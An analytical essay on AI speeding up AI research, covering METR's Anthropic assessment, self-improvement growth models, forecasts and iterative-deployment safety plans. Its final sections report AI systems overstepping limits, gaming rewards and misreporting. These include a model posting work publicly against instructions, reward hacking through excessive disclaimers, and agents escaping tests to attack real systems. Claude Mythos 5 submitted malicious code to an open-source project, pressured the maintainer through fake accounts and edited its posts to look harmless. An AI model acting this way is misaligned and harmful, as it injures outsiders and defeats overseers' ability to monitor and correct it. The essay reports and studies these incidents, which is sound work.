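
METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of twice the old rate. AI's share is even less certain than the speed-up itself. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause.

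Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The findings therefore deserve more trust than a company's own announcement, but less than a study whose data anyone can examine.

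The result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's description of its own pace also lagged behind. Its public risk report in August described a less than twofold speed-up. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubled pace of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold.

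Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though she had not worked on the assessment or seen the hidden evidence. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

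### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

A month earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the AI model of that name, reached a different conclusion. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, but the company credited extra computing power and investment in the organisation.

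Both findings could be correct. Anthropic may have gone further in automating its research, and METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with an uneven speed-up. The words "end-to-end" also matter, because AI can make programming many times faster without speeding up the whole process much if researchers then wait for experiments to run.

Neither company's evidence is fully independent, because Google assessed itself and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. Google's position may also be changing. The News International reported on 29 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in its recent gains. The evidence for a large acceleration is therefore reasonably good for one company and weak for the industry.

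### Progress by experiment

AI research itself depends heavily on trial and error. Law (2026), in *Theory-Free Takeoff*, argues that AI progresses this way, without needing scientific revolutions.

The nanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. According to the contest's public log, the time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 3 minutes in January 2025, over about twenty records that each cut it by roughly 13 percent on average. Contestants changed, for example, how the model adjusts its internal numbers during training or how precisely the chips store them. They did not need a theory of why a change worked, because they could check whether it did by timing the training run and testing the model's accuracy.

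These experiments meet all four conditions for trial and error. A failed run uses only a few minutes of computing, everybody can see that it failed, the next contestant starts from the best version so far, and the cycle takes less than a day. Gains on a small model may not carry over to a large one, but developers can test that too.

AI can now do some of this work. METR judged Mythos 5.2 mainly on a limited-budget version of the speedrun, along with information from Anthropic. An AI agent can propose a change, run it and read the result without waiting for a person, so it can make many more attempts than a human contestant.

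Safety is harder to measure automatically than capability. Developers can measure how often a model refuses a dangerous request, but no automatic score shows whether it would behave well in an untested situation. A training change that makes a model more capable usually shows up in its scores within hours or days, but a fault introduced by the same change may show up much later or not at all. AI's capabilities can therefore follow the trial-and-error pattern of earlier technologies very closely even if its safety does not.

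### How far AI advances during one correction cycle

With METR's doubling times as D, the earlier formula 2^(C/D) gives the growth in the time horizon during a correction cycle of C months:

| Length of correction cycle | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 11 | 100 |

Suppose a fault appears in a model with a 27-hour horizon and takes a year to fix. By then, the best models would have a horizon of about 90 hours (a little over two working weeks) at the older rate, or 270 hours (nearly seven working weeks) at the newer rate. After two years at the newer rate, the horizon would be 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over any given period, so it affects long correction cycles much more than short ones.

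To keep the growth at 3.3-fold, people would have to shorten a twelve-month cycle to about six months. Some earlier cycles were far longer, such as the one for American boilers, which took about a century.

Falling prices also shorten the available time. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, or 92 percent, compared with 57 percent a year for DNA sequencing and 39 percent for transistors in Farmer and Lafond's data. For example, answering PhD-level science questions with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Within eighteen months, it cost 0.04 cents.

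If only a few large companies can afford a dangerous ability at first, many more people may be able to afford it before a twelve-month correction is finished. Lower prices also make correction easier, because researchers can run 13 times as many tests for the same money.

The calculation assumes that the trend on METR's mostly software-based tasks is a guide to the abilities that matter for the fault. If Naam is right about real work, growth there is much slower. The calculation also assumes a constant doubling time, but AI that speeds up its own development would shorten it, and a shortage of computing power would lengthen it. Finally, it assumes that the correction cycle is fixed, although AI could help people find and repair faults.

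Some remedies for AI problems will keep working on much stronger systems, while others will fail as soon as a model gains one particular ability. A tenfold longer time horizon therefore does not make a remedy ten times less effective.

Finally, the table assumes that developers keep releasing stronger models while they work on the fix. A company could hold back its next model until the fix was ready, but its competitors' models would keep improving.

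## Models and forecasts of AI that speeds up its own development

The estimates of how far AI advances during one correction cycle assumed a constant doubling time. If AI takes over the research that improves AI, the doubling time could keep shrinking. Several new generations of models could then appear before people had diagnosed a fault in an early one.

Institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that institutions may not speed up when AI research does. Safety research might keep pace, partly because AI systems leave detailed logs of their work that people or other AIs can check. But Chan and colleagues think safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because safety is harder to measure. Researchers who leave the daily work to AI may also lose the knowledge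 they need to notice its mistakes.

Nobody has yet seen AI run this loop without people, so the evidence comes from growth models and from forecasters' judgment.

### The growth model

The usual model adapts the economist Charles Jones's account of how research raises productivity:

dA/dt = θA^(1−β)E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, such as how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power, and E is research effort. θ sets the overall pace. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. λ measures how much extra effort helps, given that researchers working at the same time may duplicate each other's work.

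Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = θA^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves. If β is larger, growth slows down. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, so growth accelerates when r is above 1. Each time A doubles, the time needed for the next doubling changes by a factor of 2^(β−λ). Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month:

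| | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.5 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.71 times | The same | 1.41 times |
| Fifth doubling | 0.25 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| First ten doublings together | 3.3 months | 10 months | 75 months |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. When β is 0.5, the formula reaches infinity after about 3.4 months. Real software cannot improve infinitely, so r would have to fall as the software approached physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

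AI that speeds up its own development could still improve very quickly even if each doubling takes longer than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, describes a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. A value of r below 1 would rule out runaway growth, but progress might still be too fast for people to keep up.

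### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research, by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If software quality doubles once each time total effort doubles, r is 1. If it doubles twice, r is 2. Forethought reports these central estimates from Epoch AI:

| Type of software | r |
|---|---|
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
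| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of these to advanced AI. The range for r in computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4, so even there r could be above or below 1. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers, and it measured how efficiently developers could train the systems. The number of AI researchers that can run on a chip depends instead on how efficiently they run once trained.

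Epoch AI staff have since criticised this kind of estimate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for language models by counting published papers, and again got a central value above 1 with very wide uncertainty. But a count of papers on language misses ideas from other fields. For instance, language models depend on residual connections, which owe much to work on computer vision.

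Ho and Whitfill then tried figures from OpenAI for the years after it released ChatGPT. Software efficiency was growing at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, which means it tripled annually. Spending on computing power grew at 1.3 and staff numbers at 0.85. They gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research effort, so dividing the growth of output by the growth of effort gives

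r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is almost exactly on the threshold, and a small error in any of the inputs would move it to the other side.

The published estimates are less independent than they look. Forethought's follow-up paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, acknowledges that both Forethought papers draw heavily on one set of 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues. Ho and Whitfill's counts of papers follow the same approach as earlier work.

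More fundamentally, the model treats smarter AI as equivalent to a larger quantity of the same AI. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably achieve little. A smarter researcher may be worth far more than an additional one, which would make r higher than estimated. But intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, which would make r lower.

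### The computing-power objection

The growth model makes research effort depend only on the number of AI researchers. The main objection is that these researchers learn by running experiments, so a million of them would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips.

Ho and Whitfill show how much difference it could make. Let K be computing power for experiments and L the amount of research labour, and suppose that effort is

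E = K^ε L^(1−ε)

If K stays fixed while L grows with A, growth accelerates only if (1 − ε)r is above 1. They set ε at about two-thirds because they guess that computing power takes 59 to 75 percent of companies' research spending. This divides r by about three, which puts all their estimates below 1. Of Forethought's five figures, only the one for logic puzzles would stay above 1.

In this formula, extra researchers always help a little. Many economists prefer one in which the shortage of chips eventually stops progress from getting any faster:

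E = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, each input limits how useful the other can be. Set K and L to 1 at the start, then let L grow without limit. L^ρ shrinks to nothing, and E can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ):

| ρ | Largest possible speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, sets out the economists' case using a ρ of −0.2. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress only about thirtyfold. This limit would prevent endless acceleration, but it is not very reassuring. Forethought estimates that AI software doubles roughly every six months, so at thirty times that pace it would double every six days.

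There are few data on ρ, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate two versions of a model. Labour could replace computing power in the basic version, but not in the version that allowed for the growing size of the leading models and hence of realistic experiments. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and data from four companies are not enough to determine that.

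The futurist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the loop is far too weak even to sustain itself. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published that September, he calculated that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to do so. He argued that ideas keep getting harder to find and that companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which weakens that last point but does not show that progress is running away.

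### What the Anthropic finding changed

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks people drew two different conclusions from METR's finding and should keep them apart. One is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. The other is that progress will go on accelerating after that, without more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, finds strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for continued acceleration, which depends on every link in the loop:

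| Link | Davidson's view after METR's report |
|---|---|
| A better model does more research work | Much stronger than he had thought |
| More research work increases total research effort, even with the same chips | Stronger than he had thought, but computing power could still become a limit |
| More research effort produces a better model | A little stronger than he had thought |

If computing power were a severe limit, faster research work would hardly have mattered. Davidson therefore takes a speed-up of about two as evidence against the strictest versions of the objection, such as a ρ of −1 in the table above. It is not evidence against a limit that takes effect later, which he always considered more plausible. He concludes that the loop "still could go either way".

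Davidson also argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must think at least one link is stronger than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that more computing power for experiments could explain the speed-up instead. METR found that faster growth in computing power for training explained little of the speed-up, but it did not rule out computing power for experiments. Anthropic would have had good reason to give its researchers more chips as AI made them more productive. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth in experimental computing power would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no additional help from AI.

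Tadepalli infers from Anthropic's incentives that the company used extra chips, but has no figures for them. If it did, part of its speed-up came from those chips, and the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own development may be little stronger than people thought. Davidson's evidence against a severe chip shortage would also be weaker, because the extra chips would have relieved the shortage.

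Tadepalli also doubts that AI has multiplied researchers' output as much as they report. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff said the latest model made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of choice, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies research work became only about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

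Full automation would matter even if the feedback loop were weak. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast without further acceleration, and he thinks people could not cope with that. Time horizons grew 3.3-fold during a twelve-month correction cycle at METR's older doubling time of seven months, and they would grow about 35-fold at three times that pace.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

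The best-known forecasts of self-improving AI come from the AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the group's scenario, *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe AI going from fully automating programming to superintelligence within a single year. They chose 2027 because it was the most likely year in their forecasts, though their median dates were somewhat later.

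The group uses several milestones:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to program.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* does the same for AI research as a whole, so that the company would prefer it to the world's best human team without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

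The dates have moved a great deal in nineteen months:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI matching top humans at virtually everything: medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 from three of the authors |
| November 2025 | The same milestone: 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: Kokotajlo gives a 50 percent chance before 2029 |
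| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027. Top-expert-dominating AI: 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028 |

The November forecast comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and assumes that nobody deliberately slows development much. METR's report influenced it most. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by November below 4 percent.

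Extrapolations of several recent trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do and the speed-up its staff report, gave dates for a superhuman AI researcher from July 2027 to mid-2028. The same forecasters' full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave a median of February 2027. These methods use different trends, but most depend on information about a single company, and some use the staff reports that Tadepalli distrusts.

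Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or slowdown, because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that plans should allow for superintelligence in 2027, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher that year at somewhat under 50 percent and worries that some people treat it as the expected outcome. He reports that Paul Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky that people would learn a lot from weaker systems, now thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months and also wants a pause.

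Tadepalli notes that people who expect superintelligence to take longer usually doubt the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an AI that surpasses experts in everything. They argue that outside factors, such as the need to collect data in fields other than AI research, will slow it down. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not thought about it enough to take a side. He points out that METR studied only progress towards automating AI research, so its report is not evidence about that later step.

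### A pilot study of forecasters

Before these events, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small study of the same question, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). They asked 8 people with experience forecasting AI and 10 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed.

The question measured progress by "effective compute", which combines spending on computing power with improvements in software. If a new model uses twice the computing power and its software needs half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The rate of progress would count as having tripled if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

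The AI forecasters gave this a median chance of 20 percent, and the superforecasters 8 percent. When asked to suppose that AI could do better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups moved to 20.5 and 18 percent, which removed most of their disagreement. High scores on day-long tasks made little difference, because many forecasters already expected them.

The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, or a disaster on the scale of Covid-19. The AI forecasters' median probability was above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained when the forecasters supposed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The AI forecasters generally assumed that such a speed-up meant AI as capable as people, which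 would transform the economy. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent extreme effects.

Eighteen people are too few for the exact percentages to mean much, and METR warns that the AI forecasters do not represent AI experts in general. The overall pattern is more useful, and it suggests that better measurements of AI research might lead forecasters to agree on how fast AI will improve while still disagreeing widely about what would follow.

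### Common ground with "AI as Normal Technology"

In November 2025, Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors published a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades. The central concept of the statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do nearly everything they can, but faster and more cheaply.

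Both sides agreed that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until strong AGI, and that automating part of AI research would speed it up only moderately because the remaining parts would hold it back. They also agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it within the next decade. They thought AI might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029.

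They also agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that tests often miss ways that AI systems are misaligned, and that AI should not control critical systems by itself. They agreed that companies should be open about their safety measures, and that rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues think a company could build strong AGI largely by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would need long contact with the real world, which would limit how fast anyone could develop it. The two acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

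This division also affects how each side would handle failures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other controls to help manage AI even if no one solves alignment. Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept this for weaker systems but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If strong AGI requires years of use in the world, people will have that time to find its faults, but if a company can build it internally, they will lack most of the feedback that such use provides.

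All five authors said in the joint statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Within a year, the AI Futures Project gave a similar milestone a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions to be graded. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) put it at 70 to 90 percent. This is a good record for a scenario that many people had dismissed as fantasy, although Lifland and Kokotajlo chose the measures and were grading their own predictions.

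The prediction that matters most here, how much AI would speed up research, did worse than the average. According to an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, the group itself at first estimated that the speed-up was only 17 percent of what it had predicted by then. Test scores and data-centre construction had done much better and raised the average. By November, the same group calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

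Part of that swing may be real, and part may come from switching to METR's estimate at one company. Either way, forecasters had a poor idea of how strong the loop was even while it was operating. The AI Futures Project had made the opposite mistake months earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the new model assumed less help from AI before that point.

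The error occurred even though different forecasting methods agreed. In the August update, three ways of forecasting when an automated coder would arrive gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as some reason for confidence, though he had supplied the main guesses for all three. Less than three months later, he moved his forecasts earlier again because of METR's report.

The scenario's predictions about politics were less accurate than those about technology. It predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, and its authors consider their forecast of public attention to AI their largest numerical error. People's reactions are hard to predict, but they help determine how quickly a society notices and corrects a fault.

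### Forecasting without a precedent

No one can test a model of AI fully automating AI research against past cases, because this feedback loop has never run. Farmer and Lafond, by contrast, could test their formula for technology costs on thousands of past forecasts. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's model describes economies whose research effort grows by a few percent a year, whereas research effort in this loop could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The model also allows an unlimited number of researchers to make unlimited progress almost at once, although in practice experiments take time and some discoveries have to come before others.

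A commenter on Forethought's follow-up paper complained that half the inputs to one of its important estimates were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The commenter added that readers might mistake the formal presentation for evidence.

The models still help identify which facts matter and what to measure. They show that AI can improve AI without causing runaway growth, and that a chip shortage could prevent runaway growth but still allow a dangerous speed-up. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power to see how much it limits their work, and testing how often improvements found on small AI models also work on large ones.

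Such experiments may not settle the question in time. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that AI systems unable to do every part of the research will show diminishing returns, even if a later system that can do all of it would not. If so, weak results now would be poor evidence about full automation, and the first decisive test might come only when AI is already running the whole research process. People could still learn from that test if they kept the ability to stop the process, but with a doubling time of days, they would have to notice a problem and act before the next generation of models took over the research.

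## Tests and incidents: whether faults in AI systems are found and fixed in time

Companies already release AI systems, find faults in them and try again. Two leading developers have made trial and error part of their safety plans. Their record since 2025 shows that they can stop a misbehaving system quickly once somebody notices the problem. They have been slower to find out why it misbehaved, and it is getting harder to tell whether a newer model is really better.

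### Two plans that rely on trial and error

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases gradually more capable systems so that people can find faults in use and fix them before the next, stronger system. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a single leap. In that case, developers could practise for AGI only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, which is how OpenAI explains its decision to hold back the language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects the first AGI to be one in a series of increasingly useful systems, with people learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

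The plan depends on each system being similar enough to the last for the lessons to still apply. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expects that some future models may be too risky to release normally. It might then limit access to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the models develop.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this account. He had worked on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages, and he considered the staged release an early case of iterative deployment, not a mistake the company had outgrown. Fortune (2025) reports his worry that the new wording favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a rule, a fault that tests missed would not delay release.

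OpenAI's best example of the approach is a limited internal trial, begun in 2026, of a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying and sometimes got round it. It once posted its work publicly after staff had told it to use only an internal channel. OpenAI's existing tests had not covered such failures, so the company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, retrained the model and added a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each step separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. By 20 July, when the company published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff had been using the model again for several weeks without a serious problem.

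Anthropic has a similar plan for the first AI systems that match human experts. The researcher Sam Bowman set it out in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. He thinks developers are unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time to get it right at the first attempt, so they should concentrate on catching and fixing their mistakes:

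1. Train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest with the methods available.
2. Examine it in many different ways, for instance by studying its inner workings and by trying to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If a warning sign appears, find its approximate cause.
4. Go back to a point in training before the problem, change the training and try again.
5. When no warning signs remain, release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If a new sign appears, return to the third step.

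Bowman hypothesizes that the process will probably reach a model without warning signs after a fairly small number of attempts, and that this model will very probably be aligned. No single test is reliable enough, but he expects half a dozen largely independent tests to catch any dangerous misalignment in a system of roughly human ability.

### Whether fixing faults selects for hidden ones

Bowman acknowledges that if developers keep changing a model until it passes their tests, they may end up with one that is merely good at passing tests. He thinks they might repeat the process thousands of times without much harm if the tests are excellent and varied, but with only two or three tests, a handful of repetitions could produce a dangerous model that passes.

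Repeated failure is a bad sign even if it does not weaken the tests. Suppose that the tests catch 95 percent of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and that developers keep making fresh attempts until a model passes. How far they can trust that model depends on how often their training works:

| Chance that one attempt produces an aligned model | Average attempts before one passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
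|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 10% | 7 | 31% |
| 1% | 17 | 83% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a pass after two attempts deserves more trust than a pass after seventeen. A long run of failures suggests that the training rarely works, so the model that finally passes is more likely to be one of the few bad ones that the tests miss. Developers can avoid this problem by learning the cause of each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. If they only remove the symptom that the test detected, later attempts may be worse than the table suggests.

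Anthropic has tried this process on real models. In February 2026 its staff saw Mythos Preview earning rewards in training without doing the assigned tasks properly. For example, the model earned a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks and resumed from an earlier version. By spring, its staff were creating training tasks faster than they could check them, so in April the company stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks for faults and returned them to use only after fixing them. But human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some bad tasks stayed in use.

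To test how much those faults matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. The company's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment is good evidence that at least some dangerous behaviour has an ordinary cause that developers can find and remove, though Anthropic says cheating in training is not the only cause of its models' faults.

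Fixing one fault also leaves others to find. Anthropic reports substantial progress on earlier tests in which models blackmailed people, but further searching found agents that altered records, hid changes to code, mislabelled transcripts and coached a person to act for them.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company had decided something was wrong, and that night it gave the model extra instructions as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

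OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Among other changes, it had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other training signals that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway. Wentworth had expected training on human ratings to hide this kind of fault.

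The cycle from update to withdrawal took about four days, but researchers had known about the problem for much longer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that five leading AI assistants flattered users, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Eighteen months later, OpenAI still had no test for flattery that could stop a release. After withdrawing the update, it promised to add one.

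OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the old version and ran the model on its own computers. Ordinary users could also see the update's problems within hours. A model that gave slightly worse advice on one subject, or that flattered people only after months of conversation, might have stayed in use for much longer.

### Mythos 5 and a real software project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious incident in July 2026. It was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a piece of data. AISI gave the models internet access, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

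Between 25 and 28 July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted people outside the test. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that it had sometimes been only narrowly avoided.

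AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The test itself had no monitoring, so the behaviour had continued for up to three days. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It was still using a precaution designed for weaker systems, the problem described by the fourth condition for trial and error.

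Other organisations had also missed such behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI learned of this only when Hugging Face told it several weeks later, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). After that disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems. The search overlooked some records, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, a period in which time horizons grow nearly fourfold by METR's latest estimate. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents began in different ways but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored" (*AI agents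 went rogue again*, 2026).

Anthropic also had to correct its first diagnosis. In July it thought its own three incidents were mostly operational failures, because someone had left the tests connected to the internet and the models kept describing it as a simulation. In September, after a closer investigation, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Disconnecting a test from the internet fixes an operational failure but not a biased way of reasoning, which could cause trouble wherever somebody uses the model.

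### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. To find out whether honestly mistaking the maintainer for one explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*) replayed the incident at AISI with invented responses, so that nothing reached the internet. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

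With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually told the researchers, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when they let it continue working with all 16 statements, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

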